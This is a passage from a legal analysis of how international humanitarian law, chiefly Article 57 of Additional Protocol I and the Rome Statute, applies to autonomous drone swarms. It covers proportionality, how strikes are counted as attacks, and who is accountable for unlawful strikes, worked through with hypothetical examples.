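| 57 | People who plan or decide on an attack must verify targets and minimise civilian harm, and attackers must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Nobody may be watching |

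Article 49's definition of attacks includes violence in defence, so a swarm that shoots at whatever approaches a base is carrying out attacks. The Pentagon exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, but the law of targeting still applies to them.

Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a military advantage. Recognition software may address only part of these tests. It can recognise a tank, which is military by nature, but a tank in a museum courtyard meets neither test. A school that soldiers use as a headquarters may be a lawful target because of that use, although it still looks like a school.

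The rule on doubt doesn't require absolute certainty. Schmitt finds no fixed threshold in the law, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances. But a swarm's software may well use a fixed threshold, such as a confidence score of 90%. That might be enough for a tank-shaped object on a front line that civilians left months ago, but too little for the same object beside a bus station. A commander could set different thresholds for different places, but someone would need to know where civilians were likely to be.

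### Whether a swarm makes one attack or many

The Protocol defines an attack but does not specify when one begins or ends. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes two ways to determine when an attack begins.

There are two ways to decide when a swarm's attack begins. One is to look for the moment when a person or object comes into direct danger. For a vehicle that a swarm destroys, that could be when the leader drone selects it, when the software first identifies it as a possible target, or even when somebody activates the swarm, since everything in the area is then a potential target. The other is to look for the act that triggers the violence. International rules on landmines treat placing a mine as that act, and the closest equivalent for a swarm is probably activation.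 In either case, the attack could end when the drones run out of weapons, stop searching or shut down.

The United States took a broader view in a 2019 paper that Boulanin and colleagues quote, arguing that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack and that merely activating one might not be an attack.

Suppose a swarm receives a commander's order at 10:00 and strikes six vehicles by 10:20. If the attack began when the order activated the swarm, there was one attack, and the commander had to assess everything the swarm might do. If a new attack began each time the leader drone selected a target, there were six, and no person decided on any of them at the time.

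Defenders of swarm-level control therefore have a reason to treat the six strikes as one attack. But the commander must then count the expected civilian harm from all six, and the duty to call off an unlawful attack lasts until the last drone has finished.

A sensible way to decide whether a swarm's strikes count as one attack would be to ask whether they served the same purpose, happened close together and formed part of one plan, although the Protocol contains no such test. Six strikes on one column in 20 minutes look like a single attack. But if the swarm hits a tank in the morning and a radar 30 kilometres away in the evening, the order may be all that connects the two strikes. If a shared order were enough, a commander could combine a month of unrelated strikes by writing one long order.

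New instructions can also make it harder to count attacks. Boulanin and colleagues point out that an operator who changes the target description during a mission may have started a new attack, which would presumably need a new legal assessment. Resuming a suspended attack may not count as starting a new one. If an operator who widened the target description would have to reassess the attack, it would be odd if adjustable recognition software, such as Swarm Forge requested, could widen it without anyone reassessing the attack.

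### Six vehicles and a clinic

How lawyers count attacks can determine whether a strike is lawful. Suppose the six vehicles are military supply lorries, five on open ground and the sixth beside a clinic. Before launch, the planners estimate how many civilians each strike would kill on average.

| | Vehicles | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| On open ground | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
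| Beside the clinic | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All six | 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The six strikes together are expected to kill three civilians and destroy six lorries. The strike beside the clinic accounts for 2.5 of those expected deaths but only one of the lorries. A commander could find the total acceptable and still consider that strike excessive on its own.

The Protocol sets no number or ratio for deciding when civilian harm is excessive. Harm is excessive only in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", so 2.5 expected deaths might be excessive for a supply lorry but not for a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded town. Injuries and damage to civilian objects, including the clinic, also count.

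None of the six strikes matches the average of 0.5 expected deaths per vehicle. The lorry beside the clinic accounts for one-sixth of the vehicles and five-sixths of the expected deaths. If the leader drone only had to keep the mission's average at or below 0.5, the five safer strikes would offset the dangerous one. A separate limit on each strike would prevent this.

Judging every strike alone has the opposite weakness. Suppose a column has forty lorries, striking each one would cause 0.1 expected deaths, and destroying any ten would stop the column. If forty drones each assessed only their own strike, each would attack because the expected harm was low, and together they would cause four expected deaths. The last thirty strikes would account for three of those deaths while adding little military advantage. A leaderless swarm is especially prone to this error if no drone keeps a running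 total. Designers can limit both the harm from each strike and the total harm from all strikes, since either limit alone would miss one of these cases.

Even if the total of 3.0 is not excessive, the sixth strike may be unlawful because Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. The swarm might wait until the lorry leaves the clinic, or use a smaller warhead. Suppose the figure of 2.5 reflects a one-in-four chance that ten people are queuing at the door, all of whom would die. If the drone checked the door just before impact and broke off in four out of five cases when there was a queue, the expected number of deaths would fall to 0.5. A commander who could have arranged that check cannot justify omitting it by saying that the total was already acceptable.

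When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose there were a seventh lorry in an empty field, with an expected toll of 0.1, and the swarm had only six weapons. If the drones bid for targets by distance alone, they may strike the lorry beside the clinic because it is nearer. Choosing the lorry in the field instead would reduce the total expected toll from 3.0 to 0.6.

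A swarm whose bids leave out danger to civilians can therefore comply with this rule only by chance. A leaderless swarm may also have trouble complying because the drone near the clinic might never receive data about the seventh lorry.

### Advantage from the attack as a whole

At least seven states (Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) have declared that they consider the military advantage they expect from an attack as a whole, according to the Treaty Database's entry for *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Five of them add that they do not count "only" the advantage from isolated or particular parts of the attack. Canada's declaration has a similar clause without "only", so it seems to rule out counting such advantage separately. Belgium's has no such clause and refers to the attack in its totality.

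There is a good military reason for this. Suppose the vehicle beside the clinic is the only radar of an air-defence battery and the other five are its launchers. Destroying the launchers one by one might take too long to protect the aircraft on their way, but destroying the radar would blind the whole battery. Counting the radar as just one of six vehicles would therefore leave out most of its value.

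The declarations give a commander less freedom than they might seem to. They do not define an attack, so they cannot turn unrelated strikes into a single attack. A commander who counts the advantage of all six strikes must also count the harm from all six, because comparing the advantage of six with the harm from one would defeat the purpose of the rule. The word "only", which appears in five of the declarations, also allows individual strikes to be examined. None of these declarations removes the duty to minimise harm or to choose the less dangerous of two similar targets.

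Australia also understands the rule to require a genuine expectation that the attack will make a "relevant and proportional contribution" to its military objective. A commander who relies on the attack as a whole should therefore be able to say what it was meant to achieve. "Destroy vehicles" would be a poor answer because it doesn't explain why the sixth lorry mattered.

France also declared that it does not read the rule on doubt about a person's status as requiring commanders to make decisions that conflict with their duty to protect their troops. This applies differently to drones because a drone that circles for a better look puts only the machine at risk, not a pilot. The French concern still applies if the swarm is defending soldiers who are under fire while it waits.

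### The argument for a human judgment on each target

People who think that each target needs a human decision can base their case on the Protocol's own text:

1. The duties in targeting law bind people.
2. Those duties require judgment about the particular attack.
3. Under an order to the whole swarm, nobody judges the particular target.
4. Such an order therefore falls short of what the law requires.

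The argument moves from judging an attack to judging a target, but these are not always the same. If one attack can include six lorries, a commander may have judged the attack without examining any of them.

The text of Article 57 partly closes this gap. The rule against excessive harm applies to an attack, but the duty to verify applies to "the objectives to be attacked". An attack on six lorries therefore has six objectives to verify, even if it counts as one attack. There is still a dispute about whether a person must verify them and how early this can happen.

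### Whether software can carry out a person's duty

Article 57 places the duties to verify and to minimise harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Boulanin and colleagues found three views of what this means for machines. Some states hold that people must make the decisions and judgments themselves. Others care mainly about the effects, and would let a machine do part of the work if fewer civilians died as a result. Russia, for example, has argued that machines avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The third view, a middle position, is that only people bear the duties, but they may, and perhaps should, rely on technology when it is likely to reduce harm.

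The 2019 guiding principle that accountability cannot pass to machines makes it hard to treat a leader drone as having a legal duty. But as Boulanin and colleagues observe, the principle concerns responsibility and does not settle how far a person may rely on a machine's assessment. A person's legal duty therefore does not necessarily require them to look at every potential target themselves. Air-defence crews, for example, already use radar and identification equipment to decide what is approaching.

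The duty to call off an attack is worded differently. Under Article 57, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if its unlawfulness "becomes apparent", but the article does not specify who must do this. Software that breaks off an attack when it detects a medical emblem could therefore help a commander comply, and could react faster than an operator. Designers could allow software to stop a strike on its own even if it is not allowed to start one.

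Those who insist on human judgment can reply that recognising an emblem is much simpler than deciding whether harm is excessive, which depends on the target's military value at the time. If engineers have just destroyed the bridge that a supply lorry needed to cross, destroying the lorry may no longer offer much advantage, although it looks the same. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts believe no algorithm can weigh harm against military advantage. Software can compare estimated harm with a limit, but a person would have had to set that limit before knowing about the bridge.

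Some opponents also invoke the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties have no specific rule. Human Rights Watch argues that machines lack the compassion these principles require. Others respond that a weapon without emotions may strike more precisely, and that public opinion is divided. The clause has more force against a swarm that hunts people than against one that attacks unmanned radars. It doesn't by itself settle whether a commander who orders an attack on six lorries must approve each target.

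### Whether judgment can come before the target appears

Boulanin and colleagues place the United States among the states that treat this largely as a technical matter. On this view, people can exercise their judgment in advance by describing the targets and the conditions for using force, provided the software applies them reliably in the circumstances. A commander who authorises strikes on "self-propelled guns in this valley until noon" has then judged every gun that fits the description, including any that arrive after the authorisation.

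Most states seem to accept that the permissible delay between the legal assessment and the use of force depends on the place. The delay must be shorter where the surroundings are more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. In a 2020 summary, the chair of the UN talks said states wanted human judgment to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to an attack.

This suggests that the two camps differ less in practice than in theory. On the open sea, where an assessment may stay valid for hours, one order to the whole swarm could satisfy the rule. On a market street, a commander who had to renew the assessment every minute would in effect be approving nearly every strike. A 2026 Just Security example, in which a tank column scatters before the swarm arrives, falls between these cases. If planners had estimated civilian harm for tanks on an open road, their estimate would no longer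 be valid once the tanks had driven into villages.

Opponents of early judgment also rely on Article 57's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians. Some states and experts infer from this that a person must supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Others object that such a rule could make fire-and-forget missiles unlawful, because crews cannot recall them after launch. They point out that the detailed precautions need only be feasible. Canada, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands have declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

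The missile comparison makes it hard to argue that the law always requires a means of recall, but it does not show that a commander may ignore one that exists. If a swarm has a working video link and an operator with time to watch it, using them is feasible, and a commander would struggle to justify not doing so.

The case is harder when the swarm's design makes supervision impossible. Suppose an armed force buys drones that can recognise an ambulance but cannot report it or break off the attack. France has declared that the duty to call off an attack requires only normal precautions, based on information available to "the person taking the decision". If an ambulance stops beside the target, the drone's camera records it but nobody receives the image. Under the French reading, the commander may not have breached the duty to call off the attack at that moment.

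The commander's earlier choice of swarm could still be unlawful. Article 57 requires feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack, so a commander who had a better swarm available would need a reason for sending this one. Belgium's declaration supports this, because it takes into account the relevant information that a commander had and "that it has been feasible for him to obtain". If only the information they had counted, commanders could reduce the number of attacks they must call off by arranging to see less.

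### Area orders, artillery and narrow limits

Defenders of swarm-level control also argue that a human still judges some targets under such an order. A commander who orders artillery fire on a treeline held by enemy soldiers judges the place, not each soldier in it. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have declared that a specific area of land can itself be a military objective.

Those declarations have a narrower effect than an order to search an area. The land must meet the same two tests as any other object. A mountain pass might meet them if capturing it would stop an advance. The possibility that tanks might drive through a valley does not make the valley or its farmhouses military objectives. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states go further and presume that anyone or anything inside a zone of heavy fighting is a lawful target. That is hard to reconcile with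 the Protocol's presumption of civilian status in case of doubt.

The comparison with artillery is also imperfect because gunners know roughly where their shells will land, while a swarm strikes wherever it finds vehicles. To estimate civilian deaths, the swarm's commander therefore has to forecast the enemy's behaviour as well as study the map. Suppose a village covers a tenth of the search area, and a strike there would kill one civilian on average, against 0.02 in the surrounding fields. If six strikes fell at random across the area, the expected number of civilian deaths would be about 0.7. If the enemy hid half its vehicles among the houses, it would be about three.

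Narrow mission limits can make that forecast much easier. If an order allows three strikes in the next ten minutes on armoured vehicles inside a walled depot that the commander has just examined on video, the commander has judged almost everything the swarm could hit. If the order instead covers any armoured vehicle in a province for a week, no one can plausibly claim that a person has judged a tank that crosses the border on day five.

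Between these extremes, the argument depends on whether judging a description counts as judging the objects that fit it. The Protocol's text doesn't settle this. Someone who thinks the law exists mainly to limit harm will ask how reliably the description picks out lawful targets, while someone who thinks it also reserves certain decisions for people will want a person to consider the object itself. Boulanin and colleagues likewise conclude that humanitarian law gives no general answer about how much human involvement an attack needs.

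### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to striking objects that are military by nature. Under these rules, a leader drone could still choose among tanks without a person approving each target.

With the ban on targeting people, software would not have to assess how people use an object, or determine whether a fighter was surrendering or a farmer with a rifle had joined the fighting. A 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC also found that people can control a weapon through its design, the surroundings in which they use it and their interaction with it, in a combination that depends on the circumstances. An order to a whole swarm could be consistent with that finding if control through design and surroundings were strong enough.

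The ICRC's proposed limits would go beyond existing law. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I allows attacks on objects that qualify as military objectives because of their location, purpose or use, and enemy fighters are lawful targets unless they are wounded, surrendering or otherwise protected. A swarm could therefore comply with the Protocol and still breach the proposed limits.

Conversely, the ICRC's restriction on kinds of target would not prevent the sixth strike in the example, because a military lorry beside a clinic is military by nature. A commander would still need to assess the people at the door.

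### Whether a swarm is a bombardment

In *Regulating armed swarms under international law* (2024), Pollard argues that a swarm is a bombardment in the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words. If lawyers assess the swarm from the moment a military decision-maker authorises its deployment, Pollard concludes, a significant number of autonomous swarm attacks would breach Article 51(5)(b), the rule against excessive civilian harm. In an earlier conference paper, *Regulating armed drone swarms under international law* (2023), Pollard accepts that the argument could not support a complete ban but thinks it could restrict swarms considerably.

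Calling a swarm a "bombardment" supports this conclusion less than the point about timing does. Article 51(5)(b) applies to any attack, not only bombardments. The word appears in Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits attackers from treating "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a town as a single objective. The label may help to establish that a swarm's strikes form one attack, but it cannot establish that the harm is excessive.

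Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one, would also be difficult to apply. A swarm that finds six tanks in a town and hits each one separately seems to do the opposite. Pollard's emphasis on authorisation suggests a possible reply, that the commander may have treated the tanks as one target because the commander had only an area and a description when authorising the attack. Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether one mission may cover several distinct targets without further authorisation, or only targets that belong to a larger, identifiable objective.

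When authorising a swarm, a commander must consider everything it may do, including its mistakes. Suppose ten enemy tanks are in a town, and 2,000 civilian vehicles pass while the swarm is searching. If the software mistakes 0.5% of those vehicles for tanks and each carries two people, the swarm could kill 20 civilians by mistake. In a desert with ten tanks but only 20 passing civilian vehicles, the same swarm would kill 0.2 civilians on average, because there are fewer vehicles to mistake for tanks.

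Lawyers could dispute whether these deaths belong in the proportionality calculation, because the drones would be aiming at the civilian vehicles themselves, and might instead treat the strikes as failures to distinguish or verify. Either way, a commander who expected ten such strikes could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. Pollard's conclusion is therefore plausible for many towns but much weaker for a desert or open sea. How many real deployments would be unlawful depends on error rates and traffic, which can't be determined from the treaty.

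Pollard gives two examples of orders to a swarm. The first, to attack only enemy tanks, might satisfy the principle of distinction if the software can tell a tank from a pick-up truck carrying a scaffold bar. The second, to attack all males of military age, would be unlawful even if one soldier with a rifle carried it out, because age and sex do not make someone a fighter. The second order shows how dangerous a badly chosen target description can be when many drones apply it. But it is unlawful whether or not the bombardment argument holds, so the order against tanks is the better test of that argument.

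### The reasonable military commander

Lawyers often judge proportionality by asking whether a reasonable military commander, with the same information as the real one, would have expected excessive harm. *Combat Drones* (2018) raises the question of whether a drone swarm's chain of command could encompass the concept of a reasonable commander. It is meant to open a discussion about whether twentieth-century legal thresholds suit such weapons.

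No drone in a hierarchical swarm can be the commander whose decision is judged under the law of targeting, because the drones hold no authority, even though their hierarchy resembles a chain of command.

The standard could still help test a leader drone. Trainers could show the scene at the clinic to 100 experienced officers and run the software on the same scene. If 95 officers held fire and the software's output was to strike, the armed force would have good reason not to use it. If the output matched the officers' decision, that would be evidence of good performance, but it would not mean that a person had made the decision in a later attack.

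Investigators can also apply the standard to the person who gave the order. They would ask whether a reasonable commander who knew the software's error rate, the traffic and the position of the clinic would have authorised the swarm. This leaves the legal test unchanged but requires commanders to know much more about their weapons. Canada and Germany have declared that decisions must not be judged with hindsight, so an unforeseeable software fault would not make an order unreasonable. A fault that appeared repeatedly in tests could, at least if the results were reasonably available to the commander.

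### Legal terms as numbers

Much of targeting law relies on words that leave room for judgment, such as "feasible", "excessive" and "definite". *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) analyses these terms and argues that military AI is making the law more mechanical and objective. The clinic example shows how this could happen, because a leader drone cannot apply the word "excessive" until someone gives it a rule, such as refusing any strike that would kill more than 0.5 civilians on average.

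Lawyers can examine a written limit on expected civilian deaths before an attack, and every drone will apply it in the same way however long the operation lasts, whereas an officer's reasons may be hard to reconstruct afterwards. But the limit would apply equally to a supply lorry and to a launcher about to fire, unless the designers also assigned a value to each kind of target. Those values would need updating when a bridge fell or a front line moved. An estimate of 0.5 deaths could also be badly wrong if the software had counted the people in the street but not those inside a clinic.

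Hälterlein reports widespread scepticism that armed forces can develop and use robot swarms in compliance with distinction, necessity and proportionality. Numerical limits address part of this concern, because testers can check whether the drones stay within them. But a strike below the limit may still be unlawful. If the lorry is about to drive away from the clinic and the swarm can wait two minutes, Article 57 may require a delay, even when the expected toll is only 0.4.

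## Who answers for a swarm's unlawful strike

A leader drone that picks an unlawful target cannot stand trial or pay compensation. The state that used the swarm may be responsible for the strike, and so may individual people. The conditions for each differ, so a state can be responsible for a strike even if no one is guilty of a war crime.

### What each kind of responsibility requires

A state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that the general rules don't require fault by the state's agents, although a particular obligation may. The law attributes soldiers' conduct to their state, but it normally attributes the work of a private company's engineers to a state only if the state instructs, directs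 or controls that work, or later adopts it as its own.

To hold an individual criminally responsible, prosecutors must prove the person's state of mind as well as their conduct. The two main treaties define the required state of mind differently. Additional Protocol I covers attacks carried out "wilfully", while the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers attacks "intentionally" directed against civilians. Under command responsibility, a superior may also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

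| Basis of responsibility | What must be shown | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A breach of the state's obligations, by people whose conduct counts as the state's | None in general, but some obligations may require fault |
| War crime under Additional Protocol I | An unlawful attack that causes civilian death or injury | Wilfulness, which the Red Cross commentary and international tribunals read as including recklessness |
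| War crime under the Rome Statute | Directing an attack against civilians, even if nobody dies | Intention; lawyers dispute whether accepting a known risk is enough |
| Helping to commit a war crime under the Rome Statute | Assistance with a crime or an attempted crime | Knowledge, and the purpose of making the crime easier |
| A military commander's responsibility under Article 28 | Crimes by subordinates, which the commander failed to prevent, repress or report for prosecution | The commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known |

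For swarms, the line between recklessness and negligence matters most. A commander who knows that the software often mistakes buses for military vehicles, and launches the swarm into traffic anyway, is reckless. One who never read the test results may only have been negligent. Negligence is not enough for directly committing these crimes under either treaty, though some states punish it under their own criminal law or through military discipline.

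A failure to take precautions can make the state responsible, and a prosecutor may use it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians, but it is not a war crime in itself.

### Why a leader drone cannot be a subordinate

Command responsibility seems convenient because a prosecutor need not prove that the superior intended the crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists the three elements of Article 28: a relationship between superior and subordinate, actual or constructive knowledge of the crimes (what the superior knew or should have known), and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures.

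Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to crimes that subordinates commit, and a leader drone can't commit one, even though it receives orders and passes tasks down as a subordinate might. The statute holds only natural persons criminally responsible, and a crime requires a guilty state of mind. The superior's duties don't fit a machine either, because a commander can repair or scrap a leader drone but can't hand it over for prosecution.

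Spadaro argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine of superior responsibility presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a weapon is different from the control over people that the doctrine requires.

Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers do see a resemblance between the two relationships. Under one proposal, a commander has the necessary control if they monitor the weapon in real time and can change its instructions or abort the mission. Applied to swarms, this test could reward commanders for giving up control, because one who launched a swarm that nobody could recall might escape liability, while one who kept a working link to the swarm would have enough control to be liable.

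Command responsibility can still apply to the people who set up, approve or supervise the swarm. If an operator deliberately gives the leader drone a target description that covers civilian buses, the operator may commit a war crime, and a superior who should have known and did nothing may also be liable. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) argues that the doctrine also remains useful for defining what superiors must do to prevent such crimes.

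Command responsibility does not help when every human subordinate made an honest mistake, because the superior then had no crime to prevent. Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, rejects both command responsibility and proposals to split responsibility among several people as solutions for weapons without meaningful human control. He concludes that a human must be responsible for selecting the target and deciding to strike. That would rule out most swarm-level control, which is a lot to give up if the problem arises mainly under broad orders.

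### The comparison with a human subordinate

Armed forces routinely delegate decisions about targets. A captain may order a lieutenant to keep a bridge open and let the lieutenant decide what to attack. Defenders of swarm-level control can reasonably ask why the captain should not be allowed to give the same order to a leader drone.

The lieutenant has their own legal duties. Before attacking a vehicle that approaches the bridge, the lieutenant must take feasible steps to verify that it is a military objective. The captain's order left that choice to someone the law binds. If a leader drone makes the choice instead, the duty to verify has to stay with the captain or another person.

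A lieutenant can also recognise that an order has become unlawful for a reason nobody foresaw, and refuse it. A drone can break off an attack when it detects a medical emblem, but only if somebody anticipated that situation and programmed a response. A court can try and imprison a lieutenant who deliberately attacks civilians, and that risk gives lieutenants a personal reason to take care.

These safeguards often fail. Soldiers obey unlawful orders, and fear or anger can distort their judgment. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, describes his argument that autonomous weapons would avoid such biases and emotions and therefore hit the right targets more often. If he is correct, a leader drone might kill fewer civilians than a lieutenant. That would be a strong reason to use one, but it would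 not make anyone answerable for its remaining mistakes.

Defenders can also point out that commanders lawfully use guided missiles, which have no legal duties and cannot refuse an order or stand trial. The law therefore doesn't require everything involved in carrying out an order to be a legal person. But the crew firing a guided missile has usually selected its target, so the missile has much less to decide than a leader drone does.

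A commander may let a lieutenant choose the target, and may also use a missile, which cannot be held legally responsible. A leader drone under a broad order chooses targets as the lieutenant does but, like the missile, cannot be held legally responsible. Neither comparison shows that this combination is acceptable.

There are two ways to repair the argument. A commander can narrow the order until the drone has little more to decide than a missile, as in the earlier example of the walled depot. Or the commander can accept all the duties the lieutenant would have had. The second is coherent, but it works only if the commander can foresee enough to carry out those duties before launch. A commander who gives an order to "keep the crossing open" in a town could rarely foresee that much.

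### Is the human decision fixed at design?

In his July 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that responsibility depends on how a swarm combines its members' readings into one action. He describes three patterns:

- A small group attacks only if every drone reaches its own targeting threshold. Oktenli considers responsibility fairly easy to trace here, because people's confirmations are explicit and recorded.
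- A large, distributed operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets. Responsibility spreads across the group, and no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful.
- One lead element coordinates and the others follow. The decision is easy to locate, but investigators must ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

The first two descriptions confuse how drones combine their results with who makes the decisions. If software checks each drone's threshold, five drones can confirm a target without any person looking at it. An operation can also accept heavy losses and still have a person decide on every strike. Spider's Web did not depend on any single drone, but each drone reportedly had its own pilot.

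Oktenli claims that engineers determine the point at which a human decides when they design the swarm. This is right in one respect, because a commander can't add an approval step that the software lacks.

People still set the mission limits on the day. A commander might give a swarm three specific vehicles as targets in the morning, then authorise it to attack any armoured vehicle in a district that afternoon. The drones combine their readings the same way both times, but the commander decides far more in the morning. Bo and colleagues note that commanders may adapt an autonomous weapon's parameters during deployment, which blurs the distinction between its developers and its users.

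The design therefore sets where a person can intervene, while the commander and operator determine how much they decide at those points. An investigator who considered only the design would excuse the afternoon's commander too easily, but judging the order without considering the design might mean blaming the commander for not checking an image that the software could not show.

### Four obstacles to tracing responsibility

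Oktenli takes four sources of difficulty from the 2022 study, which he attributes to Boulanin alone. He lists them as unsettled law, unpredictable software, the number of people involved, and how hard it is to foresee what the system will do when a commander commits to using it.

The fourth difficulty on the study's own list is instead investigation, meaning whether anyone can collect and assess the evidence afterwards. The study treats foreseeability as part of the problem of unpredictability. Oktenli describes foreseeability as the only difficulty that is partly an engineering problem, but engineers can also help with investigation by building a swarm that keeps better evidence. Bo and colleagues therefore describe investigation as a possible opportunity as well as a challenge.

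Even when investigators know exactly what happened, they may be unable to assign responsibility because the law is unsettled. Under the Protocol, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some lawyers think this rule covers only deliberate attacks on civilians. On that reading, a strike on a civilian bus that everyone involved believed was military would not breach it. The same strike might still breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks if those responsible were reckless about what they hit.

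States also disagree about how to divide responsibility among many people. Some describe the decision to use an autonomous weapon as spread across a network, while others say the weapon carries out one commander's intent. Bo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect everyone involved to know everything. A commander may normally assume that the weapon's testers worked in good faith. But if each person relies on the one before, a serious fault can get past several people, none of whom has the knowledge that a criminal conviction requires.

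### A bus mistaken for a troop carrier

A commander authorises up to six strikes on armoured troop carriers in a district during the next half hour. The leader drone classifies a city bus as a troop carrier with 93% confidence, above the required 90%, and sends its position to three followers. The operator's screen shows the label "troop carrier" but no usable picture. All three followers hit the bus and kill civilians, whom nobody intended to attack.

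The followers had only coordinates, so their three strikes are not evidence that the leader's mistake was reasonable.

A prosecutor would probably have to treat the swarm's designer as someone who helped commit a war crime. But there may be no such crime if the commander and operator made honest mistakes. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor would also need to prove that the designer acted for the purpose of making the crime easier, and writing poor software for profit doesn't meet that test. The designer may have finished the work years before the war, which is another obstacle because a war crime needs a sufficient connection to an armed conflict.

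The case would look different if the designer had updated the software during the war, known that a commander planned to use it against civilian buses, and disabled a check to help. If the designer had only hidden poor test results from the armed forces, the commander would have a better defence, but the designer might still be liable under domestic law.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If the weapon's legal reviewer never examined how the leader drone chooses targets, the state may have breached this duty. To convict the reviewer, a prosecutor would need to show that the reviewer took part in a crime with the knowledge the law requires. Carelessness would more likely lead to disciplinary action.

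A careful review can also provide evidence against the commander. If the reviewer approved the swarm only for open country and the manual said so, the commander's use of it in a city could help to prove intent or knowledge.

**The commander.** Here the main evidence would be what the commander knew about the software and the traffic. If tests showed that the software mistakes 2% of buses for troop carriers, independently of one another, the chance of at least one mistake rises quickly with the number of buses:

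*1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of buses*

The chance that the swarm will misidentify at least one bus is about 10% if it encounters five buses, 64% if it encounters fifty and 98% if it encounters two hundred. A commander who knew the error rate and expected five buses took a risk, while one who expected two hundred was almost certain that the swarm would misidentify a bus but didn't know which one.

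That difference could affect the charge. Bo and colleagues explain that being virtually certain an attack will hit civilians counts as intent under both treaties, but it is more doubtful whether recklessness is enough under the Rome Statute. When a swarm examines many vehicles, a small risk of hitting civilians in each case can become a near-certainty over the whole mission. The defence could still argue that foreseeing an error somewhere in the traffic is not the same as directing an attack at civilians. That argument would be weaker if the commander had received reports of earlier bus strikes and changed nothing.

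To convict the operator, a prosecutor would need to show that the operator realised the target was a bus, had time and a working link to stop the attack, and chose not to. Even then, it is unsettled whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing a war crime. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about crimes by omission, so the statute does not contain one.

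In this case the operator saw only a label. Negligence would be easier to prove if a camera view was available and the operator ignored it. If the software offered no camera view, investigators should return to the people who designed and accepted the software.

A more senior commander could bear command responsibility under Article 28 only if the commander or operator was proved to have committed a crime. In that case, a superior who had received reports that the unit was deliberately loosening target descriptions could be liable for doing nothing. If the strike on the bus was an honest mistake, Article 28 would not apply, however poor the superior's supervision was.

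An unlawful strike is simple to attribute to the state, because the state's armed forces launched the swarm. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that this link always holds because a commander is responsible for authorising the weapon. It proposes treating a future weapon much like an organ of the state if the weapon could rewrite its own rules beyond a set framework. That would add little for ordinary swarms, since the people who launch them already act for the state.

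Establishing the breach would be harder. Switzerland has argued that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when an autonomous weapon malfunctions. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Failure to take feasible precautions is a firmer basis for finding a breach. Investigators could show that the swarm had a camera image clear enough to reveal a bus, that sending it to the operator would have taken five seconds, and that the attack could have waited. If the state was in breach, it would owe full reparation.

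On the original facts, there may be no individual to convict. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) likewise concludes that if nobody intended an autonomous weapon's violation or acted recklessly, nobody is directly liable for the crime.

Three human pilots who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier would also lack the intent for a war crime. Heller's comparison with human error has merit, since the law has never guaranteed a conviction for every civilian death. But a pilot who saw children at the windows and fired anyway could be guilty because of what they knew at that moment. When only software observes the target, no person has that knowledge, so prosecutors must rely on what people knew before the strike.

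### Reviewing how the swarm decides

Oktenli proposes that the Article 36 review should cover the rule the swarm uses to combine its drones' readings. Before the swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to identify where human judgment enters in each mode of operation. For the swarm that hit the bus, those modes might include normal flight, a lost link and a change of leader.

The rule deserves this attention because it can change the error rate as much as it did in the earlier example of five drones with identical software. A reviewer could reject a rule that lets any single drone start an attack, or could require follower drones to examine the target themselves.

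However, Article 36 binds only states that have joined the Protocol, and the duty isn't generally accepted as customary law. States have agreed on few, if any, international standards for a review, and they need not publish the results. Software that keeps learning may also need repeated or even continuous reviews. Bo and colleagues report some agreement that a change requires a new review if it affects how the law applies to the weapon, but it is unclear how anyone would identify such a change.

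Even in an excellent review, the reviewer can't check which buses will be running on the day of the attack. The reviewer can restrict the swarm to places without buses, but the commander still has to follow that restriction.

### What records can prove

A good record could show which sensors agreed, how confident the software was, when each step occurred and whether the software's classification kept changing. In the bus case, it might show that the leader switched between "bus" and "troop carrier" six times before sending the followers, which would be evidence that the software should have referred the target to a person. The US Senate committee's draft would require such records.

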